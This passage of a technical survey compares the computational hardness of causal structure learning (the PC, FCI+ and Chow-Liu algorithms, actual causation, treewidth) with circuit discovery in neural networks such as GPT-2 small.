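The problem also stays hard with an independence oracle, an idealised device that immediately returns whether two variables are independent given a set of others. The reduction builds the true graph, including its hidden variables, so a program can quickly answer any independence question by checking d-separation in that graph. This program could replace the oracle in any fast algorithm that relied on one, and the algorithm would still solve feedback arc set quickly. The same argument applies to oracles that return the joint probability of a few variables or the amount of information two variables share.

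The problem remains NP-hard when each variable is limited to three parents, because neither wiring gives any variable more than three. The theorem therefore holds for every limit $k \ge 3$. Chickering and colleagues left open the case of a two-parent limit with unlimited data, but suspected that it is also NP-hard.

### The PC algorithm on four variables

Another family of methods uses independence tests instead of scores. The best known is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It assumes causal faithfulness, which can fail in practice. It also assumes that no hidden variable is a common cause of two visible ones.

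In one example with four variables, the true graph has Smoker and Pollution both causing Cancer, and Cancer causing XRay. Given an independence oracle, PC recovers this graph as follows.

1. Draw an undirected edge between every pair of variables, which makes six edges.
2. Test each pair without conditioning on anything. Smoker and Pollution are independent, so delete their edge and record that the empty set separates them. The other five pairs are dependent.
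3. Test each remaining pair given one other variable that is still a neighbour of either. XRay is independent of Smoker given Cancer, and of Pollution given Cancer. Delete both edges and record Cancer as the separating set. Only the three edges that touch Cancer remain.
4. Test the remaining pairs given two neighbours. All three stay dependent. Cancer has only three neighbours, so there are no larger sets to try.
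5. Look for two unconnected variables with a common neighbour. Smoker and Pollution have Cancer in common, and Cancer is not in the set that separated them. It must therefore be a collider, which gives Smoker → Cancer ← Pollution.
6. Orient any other edge whose direction now follows. If XRay pointed into Cancer, then Cancer would be a collider between Smoker and XRay. But conditioning on Cancer made those two independent, so the arrow must run from Cancer to XRay.

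The algorithm takes 17 tests if it tries the two removable edges first in step 3. SGS, an earlier algorithm that tries every conditioning set for every pair, takes 24.

PC recovers every arrow here, but in other graphs, such as the chain Smoker → Cancer → XRay on its own, it has to leave edges undirected. Its output, called an essential graph, has an arrow only where the edge points the same way in every DAG with the same independencies.

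PC can limit its search to neighbours because, when there are no hidden common causes, the parents of one of the two variables separate any unconnected pair. The algorithm never deletes a true edge if the tests are right, so those parents are always among the remaining neighbours. If no variable in the true graph has more than $k$ neighbours, PC never needs to condition on more than $k$ variables. With roughly $N^2$ pairs and $N^k$ conditioning sets for each, the number of tests is of order $N^{k+2}$. *A Fast PC Algorithm with Reversed-order Pruning and A Parallelization Strategy* (2021) gives the exact worst case as

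$$\binom{N}{2} \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N-2}{i}$$

For 100 variables with at most three neighbours each, this is about 780 million tests. SGS would need about $1.6 \times 10^{33}$.

Tests on real data sometimes give the wrong answer, especially with large conditioning sets, because few records match any particular combination of values. As Kitson and colleagues explain, wrongly deleting one edge in PC removes variables from later conditioning sets and can cause further mistakes. SGS is slower but more stable, because its decision about one edge doesn't affect which tests it runs on another. PC-Stable, a variant of PC, reduces the problem by updating the lists of neighbours only after finishing all tests with conditioning sets of a given size.

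### Sparse graphs with hidden variables

PC can go wrong when there are hidden common causes. *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* (Claassen, Mooij and Heskes, 2013) gives an example with five visible variables in which $X$ and $Y$ are independent only given $U$, $V$ and $Z$. By the time PC tests sets of three variables, $Z$ is no longer a neighbour of $X$ or $Y$, so PC never conditions on $\{U, V, Z\}$ and wrongly keeps the edge between $X$ and $Y$.

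An older algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), fixes this by also searching over variables further away. That search can have close to $N$ candidates even if every variable has few neighbours, so the worst case is about $2^N$ tests.

FCI+, a modified version by Claassen and colleagues, avoids the exponential search by reusing separating sets it has already found. Claassen and colleagues proved that any distant variable needed to separate $X$ from $Y$ already belongs to a set that separates some other pair. FCI+ therefore picks up to $k$ neighbours of $X$ and up to $k$ of $Y$. It adds the recorded separating sets for all pairs among them, then those for any new pairs, and continues until there are no new variables to add. It then tests whether $X$ and $Y$ are independent given all the variables it has collected.

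There are at most about $N^{2k}$ ways to pick the neighbours and $N^2$ edges to examine. Each new separation can also mean going back over earlier edges, which contributes another factor of $N^2$. The total is of order

$$N^{2k} \cdot N^2 \cdot N^2 = N^{2(k+2)}$$

This bound is polynomial for any fixed $k$, but for 100 variables and $k = 3$ it allows up to $10^{20}$ tests. Claassen and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is infeasible for large $N$, but report that typical cases are much easier because few edges need the extra search and most variables have few neighbours left when it begins. The factor $N^{2k}$ then drops to about $2^{2k}$, which is 64 for $k = 3$.

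### Why the two results are compatible

FCI+ efficiently learns a different kind of graph from the Bayesian networks that Chickering and colleagues proved NP-hard to learn, with the same kind of oracle and the same kind of limit on the graph. Bayesian networks contain only ordinary arrows, but the output of FCI+ can also contain bidirected (double-headed) edges. A bidirected edge $C \leftrightarrow F$ means that neither variable causes the other and that they have a hidden common cause.

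With a double-headed edge available, the core of each gadget becomes

$$V_i \to B \to C \leftrightarrow F \to V_j, \qquad E \to F$$

This needs only 12 parameters for $C$ and $F$, fewer than either wiring in the table. It also has no directed path from $V_i$ to $V_j$, so gadgets around a cycle of results cannot form a directed cycle. The output has this form for every gadget, no matter which results one would have to ignore, so it contains no information about the feedback arc set.

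Every variable in the reduction has at most three neighbours, so FCI+ could recover the causal model of even these networks in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, the hard part must be converting that model into the smallest DAG over the visible variables. Someone who wants to know what causes what can skip that conversion.

The literature does not always make this distinction. Kitson and colleagues, for example, cite the 2004 theorem as proof that learning from independence tests is NP-hard. The problem is NP-hard if the learner must return the smallest Bayesian network, but not if it must return the causal model of a sparse graph.

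Claassen and colleagues attribute their result to the causal problem breaking into smaller ones, since the tests can settle each edge largely by itself. In a minimal Bayesian network, by contrast, the best wiring of one gadget depends on gadgets elsewhere in the same cycle. Claassen and colleagues left open whether a score-based method could also learn sparse causal models in polynomial time.

### How many tests are necessary?

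Limiting the number of neighbours excludes many realistic graphs. If even one gene regulates hundreds of others, the bound $N^{k+2}$ is useless. Recent work has looked for a better measure of difficulty, usually assuming causal faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

*Causal Discovery with Fewer Conditional Independence Tests* (Shiragur, Zhang and Uhler, 2024) shows that learning a coarser version of the graph takes only about $n^5$ tests for $n$ variables, however many neighbours they have. The algorithm builds up a set of variables that always includes every cause of its members. In each round, it uses about $n^4$ tests to identify variables that cannot join yet because they are downstream of a variable outside the set. It then outputs groups of variables, with arrows between the groups. If the data determine the direction of every arrow, each group contains one variable and the output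 is the full causal graph.

Two years later, *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) extended this approach to recover the whole essential graph. The problem is easy when the causal order is known. Finding out whether an earlier variable directly causes a later one then takes only one test of the pair, given all the other variables that precede the later one. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in learning the order, and the paper's algorithm, Greedy Ancestral Search, chooses its tests to do that.

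It needs $p^{O(s)}$ tests, where $p$ is the number of variables and $s$ is the size of the largest undirected clique in the essential graph. An undirected clique is a group of variables that all have edges to one another, with none of the directions determined. $s$ can be much smaller than the number of neighbours a variable has. In one example, a variable has edges to all but one of the others, yet $s$ is 2.

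They also proved that no algorithm based on independence tests can avoid exponential growth in $s$. A clique of $s$ variables has $2^s - s - 1$ subsets with at most $s - 2$ members, and the algorithm must condition on each of them. If it skips a subset $W$, the data are consistent with an order in which some variable $u$ comes first in the clique, then the members of $W$, then another variable $v$. Only tests that condition on exactly $W$ within the clique can show whether there is an arrow from $u$ to $v$, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the true graph from one that lacks this arrow. A clique of 10 variables therefore requires at least 1,013 tests, and a clique of 30 more than a billion.

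This hardness differs from NP-hardness because the bound counts queries to the oracle, not steps of computation. It would therefore hold even if P = NP. The bound also applies to checking a proposed answer, and Franquesa Monés and colleagues conclude that the general problem with an oracle is probably outside NP. The algorithm in *Membership Testing in Markov Equivalence Classes via Independence Query Oracles* (2024) checks whether a hidden graph has the same independencies as a proposed one. The exponential part of this check takes at most $n^3 \cdot 2^s$ tests, so checking is also feasible when the cliques are small.

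An algorithm that runs fewer tests can produce a less accurate graph. In simulations with 50 variables, Greedy Ancestral Search was faster than PC and more accurate on dense graphs, but less accurate on sparse ones. On a dataset of airfoil measurements with six variables, it needed 46 tests and PC needed 104, but only PC's graph correctly showed no causes among the other variables for the angle of attack, which the experimenters had set themselves.

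The algorithm in *Local Markov Equivalence for PC-style Local Causal Discovery* (2025) explores only the part of the graph around one target variable. It needs on the order of $n^{k+1}$ tests when the size of the local neighbourhoods is fixed at $k$. The graphs that algorithms like PC could recover efficiently are those in which a small set separates each unconnected pair. Ganian, Korchemna and Szeider give a nearly exact description of these graphs in *Revisiting Causal Discovery from a Complexity-Theoretic Perspective*.

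Experiments reduce the number of tests the most. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (Hou, Park and Li, 2026) considers data in which researchers have intervened on each of $d$ variables in turn, as biologists do when they alter one gene at a time and measure the others. Recovering a graph of the causal relations then takes at most $\frac{5}{2}d^2$ tests, even with hidden variables and a biased sample, and however many neighbours each variable has. For 100 variables, the limit is 25,000 tests.

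The method's first stage compares each variable's distribution with and without each intervention to find which variables are downstream of which. These results determine a single conditioning set for each pair of variables, so the second stage needs only a few tests per pair instead of a search through many possible sets. The method still needs a form of causal faithfulness, because it would miss an intervention whose effects cancel exactly.

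No method could do much better in terms of $d$. *Recursive Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2021) explains why for the case without interventions. If every test has shown independence but one pair remains untested, an algorithm cannot tell an empty graph from one whose only edge joins that pair. It must therefore test every pair at least once, which takes at least $d(d-1)/2$ tests. Hou and colleagues prove the same lower bound for data with interventions, so their method needs at most about five times the minimum number of tests.

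## Are the two problems hard for the same reason?

The best-known hardness proof in causal structure learning relies on the order of the variables being unknown, but in circuit discovery the order of computation is known. Two less famous causal problems resemble circuit discovery more closely. One is choosing the direct causes of a single variable when the order is known. The other is deciding what caused a particular event in a system whose workings are fully known.

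Few published works compare the two fields directly, so the comparison in this table and the parallels that follow from it are inferences from separate results unless a named source draws them.

| | Circuit discovery | Causal structure learning |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers have | The whole network, including every connection, every weight and the order of computation | Records of the variables' values, or in theory an independence oracle |
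| What they look for | A small subset of components that reproduces a behaviour | The graph itself, or the smallest Bayesian network that fits |
| Cost of one test | One run of the network per input, but a coNP-hard check if the circuit must match on every input | One independence test, which needs more records as the conditioning set grows |
| Interventions | Exact, cheap and possible on any combination of components | Often expensive, imprecise or impossible |
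| Noise | None, since the same input always gives the same activations | Sampling error in every test |

### What a known order removes

The two problems are hard for different reasons. In the proof by Chickering and colleagues, the difficulty is choosing the smallest wiring without creating a cycle. No cycle can form if the learner knows the order of the variables, and a computational graph comes with such an order. Yet circuit discovery can still be hard when the order is known. The ten-neuron network in the clique proof has known layers, and it belongs to a family of networks for which circuit discovery is NP-hard.

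We can compare the two problems by giving the solver extra information and seeing whether the difficulty disappears. Knowing the order of the nodes removes the obstacle in the causal proof but does not affect the circuit proofs. This test is more informative than comparing the problems that the proofs start from, which are feedback arc set on the causal side and mainly clique, vertex cover and dominating set on the circuit side. That difference alone shows little, because every NP-complete problem reduces to every other.

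The remaining difficulty is choosing a subset. In the appendix to their paper, Adolfi and colleagues call selecting a subcircuit from exponentially many the combinatorial "heart" of their problems. They also point out that the properties of the input hardly matter, because the proofs for single inputs still work when the network is made to ignore its input by setting the weights on the input lines to zero and choosing suitable biases.

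The exponential lower bounds on independence tests don't carry over directly either. They hold because the learner gets information about the graph only from test results, whereas circuit researchers can read the weights. A similar bound would apply to a circuit search that used only pass-or-fail results. Suppose a network has 20 components, every set of more than ten passes, exactly one set of ten passes, and no smaller set does. The other results don't help identify the right set of ten, so the search may have to try all 184,756 sets of that size. This bound doesn't apply to a method that also uses weights or activations, although the NP-hardness results still do.

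### Choosing parents when the order is known

Many scores for Bayesian networks are sums with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its parents. When the order of the variables is known, any choice of earlier variables as parents gives a DAG, so a learner can find the best parents of each variable separately. If the number of parents per variable is capped at a constant, trying every possible parent set takes polynomial time. For 100 variables with at most three parents each, the learner scores about 4.1 million sets.

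Without that limit, the choice of parents is itself hard, as Koivisto (2006), in *Parent Assignment Is Hard for the MDL, AIC, and NML Costs*, showed. The task is to choose the parents of the last of $n$ yes-or-no variables, given $m$ records. One common cost, called minimum description length (MDL), is

$$2^{|S|-1} \log_2 m + \beta(S)$$

where $S$ is the set of parents. The first part charges for the child's probability table, which doubles in length with each extra parent. The second part, $\beta(S)$, is the number of bits needed to describe the child's recorded values once the parents' values are known. It is zero if the parents predict the child perfectly.

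The proof starts from the dominating set problem, in which everyone outside a chosen group must know at least one person in it. Take the four people from the clique example, where Ana, Ben and Cal all know each other and Dee knows only Cal. Koivisto's construction turns them into this dataset:

| Record | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
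| Cal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dee | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Extra | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each person is both a record and a candidate parent. An entry is 1 if the two people know each other or are the same person. Cal's column predicts the child perfectly, because it is 0 only in the extra record. Ana's column does not, because it is 0 in both Dee's record, where the child is 0, and the extra record, where the child is 1. In general, a set of columns predicts the child perfectly exactly when the corresponding people form a dominating set. Repeating the dataset many times makes the penalty for any wrong prediction very large, so finding a set of parents with a low total penalty means finding a small dominating set.

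For MDL, the hardness result is weaker than NP-hardness. Each extra parent doubles the penalty for the table, but all the parents together can remove at most about one bit of error per record. The best set therefore never has more than about $\log_2 m$ parents for $m$ records. With 99 candidates and 1,024 records, that leaves about 17.5 trillion of the $6 \times 10^{29}$ subsets to try. The number of sets to try grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential, so Koivisto considers the problem very unlikely to be NP-hard.

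The problem is LOGSNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether a graph with $n$ nodes has a dominating set of size $\log n$. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that task. Even guaranteeing a cost less than twice the minimum is LOGSNP-hard. The same results hold for AIC, another common cost, and for BIC, which coincides with MDL. With normalized maximum likelihood (NML) as the cost, the problem is NP-complete if there is also a limit on the number of parents.

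The hardness proof for circuit patching is similar and also starts from dominating set. In both reductions, each person in the dominating set corresponds to one chosen item, either a parent or a neuron to patch. Koivisto's reduction for NML leaves the size limit $k$ unchanged, and dominating set is known to be W[2]-hard in $k$. Choosing at most $k$ parents is therefore W[2]-hard in $k$ as well as NP-hard, just as patching is, although Koivisto does not state this consequence.

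Two differences make circuits harder to find. Circuit size is usually a plain count, so a tenth component adds no more to it than the second, and the best circuit has no logarithmic limit on its size.

The other difference is that circuit discovery doesn't split into separate problems. Removing one neuron from a circuit changes what later neurons receive, whereas in structure learning the records stay the same whatever parents the learner gives to other variables. A circuit query would split if it required every neuron to reproduce its own activation from as few inputs as possible, with those inputs held at their original values. But this requirement is much stricter than matching the output, and the resulting circuit would include parts of the network that have nothing to do with the behaviour.

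Koivisto cautions that the hard datasets do not necessarily resemble those used in practice, and the same caution applies to the circuit proofs.

### Why circuit researchers don't need to count experiments

Interventions on networks are easy to run, so results about causal experiments might seem especially relevant. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows how many experiments it takes to identify a causal graph on $N$ variables. In each experiment, researchers randomize some of the variables, which cuts them off from their usual causes. The analysis assumes no hidden common causes, feedback or sampling bias, and no errors in the independence results.

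What an experiment reveals about two variables depends on how many of them it randomizes:

- If it randomizes one, it shows whether that variable directly causes the other.
- If it randomizes neither, it shows whether there is an edge between them, but not necessarily its direction.
- If it randomizes both, it reveals nothing about the edge.

In the worst case, each pair of variables needs two informative tests. Either one test randomizes just one of the variables and the other randomizes neither, or each test randomizes a different one.

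If researchers can randomize only one variable at a time, $N - 1$ experiments are enough for $N > 2$ variables, and in the worst case they need all $N - 1$. If they can randomize any number at once, they need only $\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1$. With eight variables, they can randomize four in the first experiment, two from each half in the second, and one from each remaining pair in the third. For every pair of variables, at least one of these three experiments randomizes exactly one of the two. A fourth experiment that randomizes nothing provides the remaining tests. For 1,000 variables, they need ten experiments instead of 999.

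The worst-case number of experiments depends on how many variables researchers can randomize at once. For 64 variables, Eberhardt and colleagues get 63 experiments if researchers randomize one variable at a time, 19 if they can randomize up to eight, and seven if there is no limit.

These experiments determine which edges exist and which way they point. By the formula, four experiments would be enough for a ten-variable graph such as the network in the clique example. But a network's architecture and weights already specify its edges and their directions, so anyone who has the network needs no experiments. Having this information doesn't make it any easier to find a circuit of eight neurons in the network.

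Halving doesn't carry over to circuit faithfulness either. It works because each experiment gives information about many pairs at once, and the graph is determined once every pair is settled. Whether a circuit is faithful can depend on larger groups of components. If any one of three heads can supply the right name, removing one or two of them has no effect, but removing all three breaks the behaviour.

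The number of experiments would matter if the nodes were concepts instead of components. Researchers might suspect that a model represents both the subject of a sentence and its tense, without knowing whether either representation affects the other. The graph over those concepts would be unknown, as in ordinary causal discovery.

### Deciding what caused one output

Philosophers distinguish general causation, as in "smoking causes cancer", from actual causation, which concerns particular events, as in "faulty brakes caused yesterday's accident". Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, define actual causation using structural equations, which give the value of each variable as a function of others. A neural network running on one input fits this framework well. Its neurons are the variables, its weights and biases supply the equations, and the input determines every value. The graph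 is known, nothing is random, and any intervention is allowed. Deciding whether something is an actual cause is therefore arguably the causal problem most similar to a local circuit query.

The obvious test for a cause, whether the event would have happened without it, fails when there is a backup. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Most people would call her throw the cause, even though Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown.

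Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, handles this by allowing other variables to be frozen at the values they actually had. $X = x$ is a cause of an event $\varphi$ if both occurred and there are a set of variables $W$ and an alternative value $x'$ such that

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\, \neg\varphi$$

Here $M$ is the model, $u$ is the situation, and $w$ contains the actual values of $W$. The formula means that $\varphi$ fails when we change $X$ and hold $W$ fixed. No smaller part of $X$ may meet this condition. Billy's throw is not a cause under this definition, and his rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that miss fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause.

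In a network, this amounts to patching the variables in $W$ with their activations from the unmodified run. Suppose a main attention head and a backup head can each copy the right name or output nothing, and the backup copies the name only if the main head is ablated. Ablating the main head alone then has no effect. If we also patch in the backup's activation from the unmodified run, where it output nothing, the name disappears from the output. By Halpern's definition, the main head caused the output and the backup did not. The link with patching is an inference, since Halpern does not discuss neural networks.

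Even for a single variable, deciding whether it is a cause in this sense is NP-complete. The proof reduces SAT to this problem. Let $X_0, X_1, \ldots, X_n$ be variables that are all actually 0, where each of $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ copies $X_0$. The outcome $Y$ is 1 only if $X_0$ is 1 and a given logical formula over $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ is true. If we change $X_0$ to 1, the other variables also become 1, except those we freeze at 0. The frozen variables count as false in the formula and the rest as true, so $X_0 = 0$ is a cause of $Y = 0$ exactly when some choice of frozen variables satisfies the formula. Everything about the system is known, including the order of the variables, so the only hard part is choosing which subset to freeze.

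The complexity depends on the version of the definition. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) determines it for the updated 2005 version and also reports Eiter and Lukasiewicz's 2002 results for the original.

| Definition | Single-variable cause | Cause with any number of variables |
|---|---|---|
| Original, variables with two values | NP-complete | Same, because causes are always single variables |
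| Original, variables with any number of values | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | Same |
| Updated | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | $D_2^p$-complete |
| Modified by Halpern | NP-complete | $D_1^p$-complete |

A problem in $D_1^p$ combines an NP question with a coNP question. An example is deciding whether the largest clique in a group has exactly $k$ members. When deciding whether a set of variables is a cause of an event, the NP question is whether changing those variables can prevent the event, and the coNP question is whether every smaller set fails to. $D_2^p$ is the same combination one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

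The original and updated definitions are usually harder because they allow other variables to take values they did not actually have. For example, they let us suppose that Billy never threw. To stop this from making almost anything a cause, both definitions add a condition that must hold for every subset of certain variables. That condition holds automatically when the frozen variables keep their actual values, as in Halpern's version. The fixed replacement values in a local circuit have a similar effect.

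The two queries differ even though they belong to the same complexity class. A proposed local circuit determines what happens to every component, but a proposed cause leaves open which other variables to freeze, so checking even one neuron may require searching over those choices.

Actual causation also has a measure of redundancy. Chockler and Halpern define a variable's degree of responsibility as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the variable decisive. In a vote of 6–5, every voter on the winning side has responsibility 1. In a vote of 11–0, five others would have to switch before a voter became decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6.

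The three interchangeable heads would each have responsibility 1/3, and the smallest blocking set contains all three. With two-valued variables and the original definition, binary search can compute responsibility with a number of NP queries that grows logarithmically with the size of the model. The same method finds the size of the smallest blocking set for one input.

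## Does restricting the graph make the search tractable?

Researchers can try to make the search easier by restricting the graph in three ways. They can (1) accept only certain graphs, such as trees, as answers, (2) rule out some edges or components beforehand, or (3) change the system they are studying so that its graph is simpler. In causal structure learning, accepting only trees makes the problem easy, but most other restrictions on the answer leave it NP-hard.

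### The best tree

*Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees* (Chow and Liu, 1968) shows how to find the best Bayesian network in which each variable has at most one parent, so that the edges form a tree. There are $n^{n-2}$ trees on $n$ variables, which is 16 for four variables and $10^{196}$ for a hundred, but the algorithm only has to score pairs of variables.

The score of a pair is its mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

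$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y) \log \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

It is zero if the two variables are independent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution $P$ and its best approximation on a tree $T$ is

$$D(P \,\|\, P_T) = \sum_i H(X_i) - H(X_1, \ldots, X_n) - \sum_{(i,j) \in T} I(X_i; X_j)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Only the last sum depends on the tree, so the best tree is the one whose edges have the most mutual information in total. Computer scientists call this a maximum spanning tree and can find it quickly. One goes through the pairs from the highest score to the lowest and adds each edge unless it would close a cycle.

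Chow and Liu give an example with four yes-or-no variables:

| Pair | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| $X_2, X_3$ | 0.189 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 0.079 |
| $X_1, X_4$ | 0.0051 |
| $X_2, X_4$ | 0.0051 |
| $X_3, X_4$ | 0.0051 |
| $X_1, X_3$ | 0.00005 |

The algorithm first adds $X_2$–$X_3$ and then $X_1$–$X_2$. The next three pairs tie, and adding any one of them connects $X_4$ and completes the tree, so three trees are equally good. Each tree's divergence from the true distribution is about 0.09, compared with 0.36 for a model that treats all four variables as independent.

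Mutual information is symmetric, so the edges have no direction. Any variable can serve as the root, with all arrows pointing away from it, and no cycle can form. This avoids the difficulty in the proof by Chickering and colleagues, where the learner has to choose directions without creating a cycle. But because any variable can be the root, the tree doesn't show which variable causes which.

Even a crude model of this kind can be useful. Chow and Liu tested theirs on digits handwritten by four people, using 96 yes-or-no measurements of each sample. A classifier with one optimal tree per digit misread 0.417% of about 12,000 test samples. The error rate was 0.901% when the model treated the measurements as independent, and 0.829% when it used an arbitrary chain in which each measurement depended on the previous one.

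### Paths, polytrees and treewidth

Finding the best path is NP-hard, as Meek (2001) proved in *Finding a Path is Harder than Finding a Tree*, even though a path is just a tree without branches and there are fewer paths than trees. Suppose one variable is strongly related to three others. A tree can include all three edges, but a path can include only two, and the best edge to leave out depends on the rest of the path.

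Meek's reduction starts from the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks whether some route along the roads on a map visits every town exactly once. Each town becomes a variable, and the dataset makes two variables more strongly related if a road joins their towns. A path through all the variables can then consist entirely of strong relations only if such a route exists. Finding the best tree is easy, but allowing only paths, which are a kind of tree, makes the problem hard. The best tree is still useful because it scores at least as high as any path, so its score limits how far a path found by a heuristic can fall short of the best one.

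The problem also becomes hard when we allow more than trees. In a polytree, variables can have several parents, but the edges form no cycle even if we ignore their directions. Allowing several parents matters when they act jointly. Suppose $X_1$ is 1 when exactly one of two fair coin flips comes up heads, and 0 otherwise. Neither flip alone has any mutual information with $X_1$, so the tree algorithm would miss the connection.

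Dasgupta (1999), in *Learning Polytrees*, scored a polytree by the uncertainty that remains in each variable once its parents are known, summed over all variables. He proved that finding the polytree with the lowest score is NP-hard when each variable can have at most two parents, and that finding one whose score is within a certain constant factor of the minimum is also NP-hard.

He also showed that the best tree is a reasonable substitute. The sum of each variable's entropy given its parents is at most $1 + U/L$ times as large for the best tree as for the best polytree, where $U$ and $L$ are the highest and lowest entropy of any single variable. Deleting all the edges into variables with several parents turns the best polytree into a collection of trees. Each variable that lost its parents then adds at most $U$ to the sum. A polytree on $n$ variables has at most $n-1$ edges, so it has at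 least one variable with no parents for every variable with several, and each variable with no parents already contributed at least $L$. If every variable taken alone is like a fair coin, then $U = L$ and the best tree's sum is at most twice the best polytree's.

This guarantee relies on properties of entropy. *Exact and Approximate Algorithms for Polytree Learning* (2026) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has a useful approximation guarantee without assumptions about the problem instance. If each variable has at most $k$ parents, a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor of $k+1$. According to *On Finding Optimal Polytrees* (2012), the best polytree can also be found in polynomial time if it is almost a tree, meaning that deleting some fixed number of edges would leave every variable with at most one parent.

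Treewidth is a more general measure of how close a graph is to a tree. To define it, one covers the graph with overlapping groups of nodes and arranges the groups in a tree. Both ends of every edge must share a group, and the groups that contain any given node must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. A tree has treewidth 1.

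Bayesian networks with low treewidth are popular because calculating probabilities with them is fast, but they are hard to find. *Exact Learning of Bounded Tree-width Bayesian Networks* (Korhonen and Parviainen, 2013) showed that finding the best network of treewidth at most $w$ is NP-hard for every fixed $w \ge 2$. Its exact algorithm takes on the order of $3^n$ steps for $n$ variables, whereas the best algorithm without the restriction takes about $2^n$. For 20 variables, that is about 3.5 billion steps compared with one million, ignoring smaller factors. *Learning Treewidth-Bounded Bayesian Networks with Thousands of Variables* attributes the extra difficulty to treewidth being a property of the whole graph, and uses heuristics to handle larger problems.

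### Restricting where edges can go

A superstructure is an undirected graph of all the edges that the learner may use. The learner can leave out any of these edges and choose the directions of the rest. Researchers usually build the superstructure from statistical tests on the data. A directed superstructure also specifies which directions are allowed.

Ordyniak and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Exact Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, worked out which superstructures make it easy to find the best network:

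| Superstructure | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Bounded treewidth and a bounded number of neighbours per variable | Linear time |
| Bounded treewidth only | Polynomial time for each fixed treewidth, but W[1]-hard |
| At most four neighbours per variable, any treewidth | NP-hard |
| Directed, with no cycles | Quadratic time |
| Directed, with no cycles after deleting one variable | NP-hard |

Low treewidth in the superstructure helps because a small group of variables then separates it into parts. For every possible order of the variables in the group, an algorithm can find the best network on each part and combine the results. If only the learned network must have low treewidth, the separating groups aren't known in advance, so the algorithm has to consider all the possibilities.

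Korhonen and Parviainen describe an algorithm of this kind for a slightly stricter problem, in which the superstructure must also contain an edge between any two parents of the same variable. Given a suitable arrangement of groups, it takes on the order of

$$(w+1)! \cdot w \cdot 3^w \cdot n$$

steps for treewidth $w$. With 1,000 variables, this is about two million steps for $w = 3$ but more than $10^{16}$ for $w = 10$.

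Ganian and Korchemna (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Bayesian Network Learning* that learning the network is fixed-parameter tractable in the treewidth alone if a variable's score is the sum of separate contributions from its parents. The coin-flip example does not meet this condition, because each parent is useless without the other.

All these algorithms find the best network within the superstructure, so if an early test wrongly rules out an edge, even an exact search cannot restore it.

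Researchers in causal structure learning can rarely use the third approach, changing the system. The PC algorithm is fast when every variable has few neighbours, but researchers cannot choose whether genes or economies have such sparse graphs.

### Simple shapes do not help with circuits

The circuit problem remains W[1]-hard even with limits on the network's depth, its weights and the size of the circuit. Requiring the circuit to have a simple shape, such as a chain of components from input to output, is also unlikely to help. The tree algorithm works because the total score is a sum over edges, but circuit faithfulness cannot be broken into such a sum, even for a chain.

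A computational graph is already a directed superstructure with no cycles, a case listed in the table as solvable in quadratic time. But that result requires each variable to have its own score, which depends only on that variable's parents, and circuits have no such scores.

Transformers are also far from trees. Each component adds its output to a shared channel called the residual stream, which is the input to all later components. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every head is connected to all 132 heads in the other layers. The treewidth of this graph, calculated from the architecture, is also 132. An algorithm whose running time is exponential in the treewidth would be little faster than trying every subset of heads.

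### Choosing fewer and larger units

Circuit researchers more often restrict the candidates. They choose the units before the search begins, and this choice greatly affects the number of candidates.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, each of which contains all the MLP neurons of one layer. These 156 components are connected by about 32,000 edges, counting each head's three inputs separately. The MLP blocks contain 36,864 neurons in total. There are about $10^{47}$ subsets of the components, whereas the number of subsets of the neurons has more than 11,000 digits.

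Sparse autoencoders make the graph larger still. Researchers train these networks to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical size of these dictionaries in the millions. Two layers with a million features each could have $10^{12}$ edges between them. Gao and colleagues also note that one earlier method needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour. By comparison, Conmy and colleagues' method selected 68 edges between coarse components for the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

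Researchers can also narrow down the components before they search. If a quick test leaves 20 heads, there are only $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ subsets, and trying them all is certain to find the smallest faithful circuit among them. As with a superstructure, the danger is that the restriction excludes something the circuit needs. For example, if any one of three heads can supply the right name, a test that removes one head at a time would discard all three, and no subset of the remaining heads would reproduce the behaviour.

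Coarse units also hide what happens inside them. A circuit can include an MLP block of GPT-2 small as a single component, but the block contains 3,072 neurons, most of which may have nothing to do with the task. Adolfi and colleagues accept that treating MLP blocks as units simplifies the search, but recommend working with neurons because they better reflect what the network computes.

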